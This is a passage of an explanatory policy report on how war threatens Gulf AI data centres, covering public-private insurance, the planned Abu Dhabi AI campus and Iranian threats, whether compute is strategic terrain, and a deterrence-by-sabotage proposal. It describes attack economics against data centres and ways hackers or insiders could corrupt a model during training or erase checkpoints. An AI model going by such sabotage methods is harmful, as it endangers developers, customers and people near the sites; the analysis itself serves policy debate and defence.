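Some insurers and brokers want governments to share the largest losses. Hinton reports that Swiss Re and the London School of Economics propose combining private insurance, capital markets and public money to cover risks such as extreme cyber attacks. Investors could contribute by buying insurance-linked securities, which pay interest but can lose their value if a specified disaster happens. For example, if an attack caused $40 billion of losses, insurers might pay the first $10 billion, investors the next $5 billion and governments the remaining $25 billion.

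Lockton Re (2025) examined public-private partnerships for extreme cyber events. Its cyber specialist, Oliver Brew, saw an emerging consensus that industry and governments need to work together, but said major questions remained about how such a scheme would operate.

Governments have helped cover war and terrorism losses before. In 1941 Britain reversed its 1937 refusal and set up a compulsory scheme for war damage to buildings, funded partly by contributions from property owners. In 1993, after IRA bombings in London, it agreed to support Pool Re, a fund that reinsures terrorism losses. The United States created a programme to share terrorism losses in 2002. Neither terrorism scheme was designed to cover a data centre in the Gulf.

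Cheap government insurance could encourage companies to build within range of an enemy's drones, or to keep every copy of their data in one region. The government could reduce this by charging more in dangerous places and requiring customers to keep backups elsewhere. It would then need to know where customers keep their data, and the customers may not know this themselves.

Another objection is that taxpayers would protect some of the world's richest companies. The case for helping Amazon is weak, since it can absorb losses of the size it has reported. Banks, hospitals and small businesses have a stronger case for cover, because they have less money and little control over where a cloud company builds.

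Governments would also have to agree on which of them pays. A data centre may be in the UAE, belong to an American company and serve customers in a dozen countries. The UAE has the most control over air defence there, but its taxpayers may object to compensating foreign businesses. A host government may also face the largest claims just when it is paying for a war.

Wood reported in November that three financial regulators had taken different approaches to data-centre outages, and that none had addressed who pays. A public scheme could fail in the same way as the bank's three policies if it treats hacking and war as separate risks. A cyber fund that excluded war and a war fund that excluded hacking would both reject a claim for a wartime state hack. A fund that paid according to the size of the loss, however the attack was made and whoever made it, would avoid this problem. But it would expose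 taxpayers to the largest losses, which private insurers have tried hardest to avoid.

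## The planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi and whether compute is strategic terrain

The UAE is building a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Iran has threatened to destroy it. Several military analysts argue that armies will now fight over compute (the chips and power that run AI) as they have long fought over ports and high ground. The campus is a good test of that argument because it is large, expensive and within easy range of Iran.

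### The campus and the chip deal

President Trump attended the unveiling of the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. The original plan was for a single site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The project is led by G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

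Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus, at a planned cost of $30 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and says the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that those 200 megawatts will cost $7.6 billion and provide as much computing power as 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. At that rate, the whole campus would cost about $190 billion. Epoch AI's timetable is rough because its latest satellite image dates from November 2025.

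The campus depends on American permission to import chips. A 2025 agreement lets the UAE import up to 500,000 AI chips a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. G42 had to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the Trump administration eased the rules further in 2026, so G42 no longer needs permission for each purchase.

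The deal also associated G42 with the United States. Responsible Statecraft notes that G42 was one of two non-American companies on a later IRGC target list.

### Threats, a redesign and an unsigned lease

On 3 April 2026 the Iranian general Ebrahim Zolfaghari published a video with satellite images of the planned campus and the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." According to Small Wars Journal (2026), he said Iran would strike if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. The campus's location had not been public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

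Iran had not carried out the threat by 6 April, according to The Next Web (2026), and no later strike on the campus is publicly known. The American strikes in July on Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant came close to meeting Zolfaghari's condition, but Iran said it retaliated against Amazon's site in Bahrain instead. Iran may have spared the campus because the buildings were unfinished or defences near the air base were stronger, but it has not explained the choice.

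The threat still affected the plans. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project. The first phase would continue with some extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground sites, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, "such as that used by the military". G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

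A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease. Officials had said OpenAI would be the first tenant and would eventually take 20% of the campus's capacity, which is all of Stargate UAE. The Journal wrote that the deal "now appears to be stalled" in the article, which MSN republished as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to the Journal, but told Reuters it was making good progress in the UAE.

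RT en Español's *OpenAI suspende proyecto de servidores de IA* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, goes further and presents the delay as a suspension after the attacks. The war probably made OpenAI more cautious, but it may not be the main reason for the delay. Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI has also pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad and no longer uses the name for newer projects.

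OpenAI is still active in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements with the emirate's government, investment funds and energy companies. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20–30 billion. It is unclear whether OpenAI has signed the lease since September.

Construction has kept to its schedule. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling, and crews were preparing for the next phase. It is not yet clear who will use the buildings. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments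 from Western cloud companies, such projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

### The case that compute is strategic terrain

In military doctrine, key terrain is ground that gives a marked advantage to whichever side holds it. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, apply the term to data centres. Emily Harding makes a similar argument in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, as does an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in The Strategist's *Cloud to ground*.

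Those who see compute as strategic terrain start from modern armies' dependence on computing. ASPI's analyst points out that AI systems for intelligence and targeting need the same kind of infrastructure as banks and government services. King's College London researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Kahn that wars fought with drones and robots could spread, because each side would want to strike the distant command centres and data centres that control the other's machines.

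AI also concentrates a lot of value in a few places. Vogt and Kollars list planned American campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. If much of an economy comes to rely on a few dozen such sites, an enemy can do great damage by hitting a handful. Harding adds that data centres, unlike data, cannot be moved. Their owners cannot hide them either, as Zolfaghari's video showed.

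Finally, the weapons are cheap. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asks who would insure a $20 billion facility that "a $5,000 drone" can take out. His price is probably too low for a Shahed, which most estimates put in the tens of thousands of dollars. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) also reports that only 253, or about 5%, of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched by 6 May had hit something.

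Those odds still favour a determined attacker. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, and Iran sends 50 at one building, the chance that at least one arrives is about 92%. At $35,000 each, the 50 drones cost $1.75 million. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will be worth about $3.8 billion once full of chips. One drone would not destroy all of that, but the strikes on Amazon showed that fire and power loss can shut a site even if most servers survive. Soliman's conclusion from the same figures, that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible", seems too optimistic for a building that a single hit could shut down.

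Vogt and Kollars also consider the capture of data centres. Developers are building them in southern Taiwan, while most invasion scenarios concentrate on the north, around Taipei, so China might want to seize the southern sites intact. This case comes closest to the ordinary meaning of key terrain, but a captured data centre is much less useful than a captured hill, because its owners could erase the data before leaving and the new occupants would need power, software, spare parts and skilled staff.

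### Why AI training is harder to move than ordinary cloud work

ASPI's analyst wrote on 10 March that the services that survived the first strikes in the Gulf were "the most intelligently distributed", not the best fortified. Amazon later lost data that customers had spread across several zones in Bahrain. Distribution is still a good approach for most cloud services, provided the copies are in different regions, but it is less useful for AI training.

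A bank's payment system might need a few hundred servers, and another region with tens of thousands can usually find room for it.

Training a large AI model can occupy more than 100,000 chips for weeks or months. Each chip does part of the calculation and exchanges results with others every few seconds over a very fast internal network. If some chips fail, the run stops, and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model.

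The checkpoint is easy to move. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), it might take up 15 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can send abroad in 20 minutes. It is harder to find another 100,000 idle chips that share a fast network.

Suppose a company needs 90 days on 100,000 chips to train a model, and drones disable the campus on day 60. The company can rent only 20,000 similar chips elsewhere.

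| What survives | Work left, in days on the original campus | Time needed on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint abroad from just before the strike | 30 | 150 days |
| Nothing | 90 | 450 days |

A checkpoint copy stored abroad saves the company 300 days, but the company still finishes four months late. Hackers could wipe out its training progress without damaging a chip if they erased every checkpoint. They could also corrupt the model slightly over several weeks, forcing the company to return to an old checkpoint once it noticed.

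Companies can spread one training run across several data centres, and Google has said it did so for an early version of its Gemini model. This limits what one strike can destroy. But all the chips are already in use, so the remaining data centres can't take on the lost work without slowing down.

Running a finished model, known as inference, is more like ordinary cloud work. A company can keep copies of the model at many sites and send each question to whichever has room, but every site needs AI chips. OpenAI has said the Abu Dhabi campus could serve users within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population, which suggests that much of its work will be inference.

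Soliman argues that inference needs to be near its users. A round trip to South Asia takes data 25–40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150–200 from the American east coast. But a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer, so many users would hardly notice the extra delay. If Iran disabled the campus, customers would suffer more from a shortage of chips elsewhere than from the added distance.

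An attack on a training campus also takes longer to cause harm. It delays a new model, whereas an outage of a bank's servers can leave people unable to buy food that afternoon. An attacker who wants immediate disruption would therefore do better to hit an ordinary cloud site, while one who wants to hold back a rival's AI would choose the training campus.

### The case against

Dennis Murphy, who studies technology and international security at Georgia Tech, doubts that the strikes mark "any significant change in the nature of warfare". He notes in Asia Times that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE, and that those that got through also hit airports and hotels. Data centres are large, fragile and without air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them simply because they were easy targets. Soliman's figures support Murphy's point that data centres were among many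 targets. Amazon confirmed two direct hits in March, compared with 253 drones that hit something by early May, so its share was less than 1%.

Murphy wrote soon after the first strikes, and later events have weakened the idea that data centres were targets of convenience. Iran published lists of sites and repeatedly targeted Amazon in Bahrain. Russia and Ukraine each hit a series of data centres in the autumn. But his broader point, that attacking data centres does not change the nature of war, can still hold. Armies have bombed factories, railways and telephone exchanges for as long as they have had bombers, and Murphy himself expects more attacks on data centres.

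Data centres may matter to an attacker mainly for economic reasons. Goldman groups them with the refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions that Iran has attacked to make the war expensive for its neighbours. A refinery is valuable, fixed and easy to see from space, and a cheap drone can set it on fire. Existing theories of war are enough to explain why Iran would attack one. The same economic motive best explains the Amazon strikes. On this view, the Abu Dhabi campus would be a very expensive target, attacked for the same reasons as a refinery.

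Countries can draw on reserves of oil but not of computing, so a customer who loses chips has to find others that are free at that moment. This makes a data centre a more painful economic target, but it does not make it a military target.

Geography also weakens the argument. Vogt and Kollars acknowledge that the United States and China will keep most of their data centres at home, which protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Iran could reach Amazon's buildings in the Gulf, but it would have to attack the United States itself to do serious damage to American AI. The most exposed sites are therefore among the less important to the large powers, though they matter a great deal to the UAE.

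Distance protects data centres better against missiles than against sabotage. Experts told Axios that American data centres could be vulnerable to physical strikes or hacking, and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace losses. A report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, warns that American planners and technology companies are unprepared, according to Bisnow. A small team could launch drones from a lorry a few miles away. But no state is publicly known to be planning such an attack, and a government that carried one out would risk war with a nuclear power.

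Soliman makes a different objection, that the strikes failed. The Gulf still has government money, cheap energy and nearby customers, and countries under threat often invest more in the industry at risk, as Taiwan did with computer chips. Much of what has happened since supports him. Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and the Saudi state-backed company Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts.

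Foreign companies have been more hesitant than Gulf governments. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data-centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while international ones were split between continuing and waiting. Iran also prompted the redesign of the campus without firing at it.

The sceptics are right about most of today's sites. The Gulf data centres were valuable economic targets, but no public evidence shows that destroying them changed the fighting. The argument that compute is strategic terrain is stronger as a forecast, and it depends on whether armies come to need particular large sites that they can't quickly replace. The reported plan for military data in the Emirati mountains is a small piece of evidence that they might.

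### Deterrence by sabotage

A 2025 proposal would give states a reason to attack AI campuses even in peacetime. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one country tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate all the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would fear either being dominated or a disaster if the country lost control of the system. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from starting a project like this.

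Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. A rival could escalate in steps:

1. It spies on the project to learn how close it is.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, for example through insiders or hackers who damage the model during training.
3. It openly attacks the cooling or a nearby power plant by hacking.
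4. It bombs the data centres.
5. It threatens other things the country values, or widens the conflict.

They think bombing would probably be unnecessary because the earlier steps should be enough. They also advise governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate and to build large AI data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

In this theory of what states would do, hacking and bombing are parts of a single policy. The same government would use either one against the same building for the same purpose, depending on how much force it needed. Few real cases come as close to merging cyber risk and war risk, and no state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI project.

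Critics have disputed almost every step of this argument. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments cannot reliably tell how close a rival is. They can count buildings and chips, but a better algorithm may produce a sudden advance that satellite images would not show. A government could miss a real threat or bomb an ordinary data centre by mistake.

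The threshold is also vague, because AI improves gradually and a company training its next commercial model may look much like a country seeking dominance. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, depends on an event everyone would recognise, the launch of missiles.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND, discusses another weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so a government that feels safe can wait. Sabotage works only before the rival succeeds, so a nervous government has a reason to act early. If the rival also has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

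Sabotage may also only cause a delay. In the training example, destroying the whole campus set the company back only 120 days because it had a checkpoint abroad. A saboteur who had to repeat the attack every few months would risk escalating the conflict each time.

The proposal's defenders can reply that a threat can work without being certain. A 30% chance of losing a $38 billion cluster might make a government negotiate. They can also say that the rivalry and the fear will exist whether or not anyone writes down the rules, so it is safer to agree on the steps in advance. This is a good argument for communication between governments, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to keep the peace.

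The Gulf strikes provide little evidence either way. They show that a state at war is willing to bomb data centres and that the damage can last for months. Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi campus to deter attacks on Iranian power plants, not to stop the UAE from developing AI. Iran and the UAE were also far behind the United States and China in AI, and the theory matters most for the rivalry between those two.

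### Comparing the defences

If governments did rely on the threat of sabotage, each would have to leave its AI data centres somewhat vulnerable. The UAE is trying to make its data centres less vulnerable. Its options differ in what they protect against and who would have to pay for them.

| Defence | Extra cost | Who usually pays | Helps against hacking? | Helps against bombing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
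| Dispersal | High, because each site needs its own power, fibre and staff | The developer, then tenants through rent | Not if all sites share the same control software | Yes, but every site in the UAE is within Iran's range |
| Burial | High, with no public estimate | The developer, perhaps with state money | No | Protects servers, but not outdoor cooling or power lines |
| Walls and blast panels | About 5–7%, according to a company that sells them | The developer | No | Some help against near misses and fragments |
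| Air defence | High, and continues as long as the threat does | Mostly the state | No | Yes, unless enough weapons arrive |
| Critical-infrastructure status | Low for the state, with compliance costs for operators | Both | Some help, through shared intelligence and security standards | Only if the state adds physical protection |
| Data embassy | Low for storage, high for computing | The state that owns the data | Only with a disconnected copy | Protects the data, but not the campus |

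Dispersal is the most useful defence against bombing. If a network were split evenly across ten sites and Iran disabled one, the other nine could keep working. But the developer loses some of the savings that made a single campus attractive, and an air force has to defend ten places instead of one. Training also requires very fast links between the sites, which an attacker could cut.

An underground data centre still needs equipment at the surface to release its heat, and a gigawatt of computing gives off nearly a gigawatt of heat. A drone could therefore stop the data centre by wrecking its cooling, though the servers and their data would probably survive. For customers, that would be much better than the permanent losses in Bahrain. Putting military data in the mountains would also separate it from civilian customers, as the law encourages.

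Fattah and colleagues quote an estimate of 5–7% for walls and panels from Integrated Security Systems. That would be $1.9–2.7 billion if it applied to the full cost of Stargate UAE. The figure would be lower if the company meant only the building, because much of the full cost is chips.

Soliman describes two ways for governments to arrange air defence, with dedicated systems around each cluster or with national systems that cover data centres along with everything else. Dedicated systems are usually cheaper for the number of sites they protect, but they raise the question of why taxpayers should pay to defend a company's servers before their own homes. A missile battery is a military objective wherever it is, so placing one next to a data centre puts a lawful target close to the staff.

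Soliman wants developers to include security in the price from the start. This may change little in Abu Dhabi, because the state already provides much of the money and a member of the ruling family controls G42. It matters more to a tenant such as OpenAI, which could pay for the security through its rent.

Official status is easy to grant but does little by itself to protect data centres. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* describes an executive order of July 2025 that declared data centres critical national security infrastructure and directed agencies to speed up permits for them. Faster permits do not protect a building from drones, and the status gives it no special protection under the law of armed conflict.

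Harding proposes stronger measures. She wants the United States to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, to share more intelligence with those companies, and to consider acting as a backup insurer. Better intelligence would help against both hackers and missiles. The threat of retaliation would have had little effect in March, since the United States was already bombing Iran. It might work better in peacetime, but it could commit American forces to a war over a company's property abroad.

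A data embassy lets one state keep its data in another country under legal protections similar to an embassy's. Estonia agreed one with Luxembourg in 2017. The host's police and courts cannot seize the servers, but this immunity does not protect them from hackers or missiles. As with the data Ukraine keeps abroad, protection against bombing depends on the enemy's reluctance to attack the host. The UAE could protect its land registry this way for a modest sum, but to replace the campus's computing capacity it would have to buy a second set of chips.

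Even an undamaged campus could lose its foreign customers if someone cut the submarine cables. Kahn reports that 17 of these cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, and that both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were in conflict zones in March.

The Emirati redesign may also include backup power and cooling, which could help against both physical and cyber attacks. If a drone wrecks the main chillers or hackers shut them down, a second set can keep the servers running. It has to be far enough from the first to survive the same fire, and its controls must be on a separate network.
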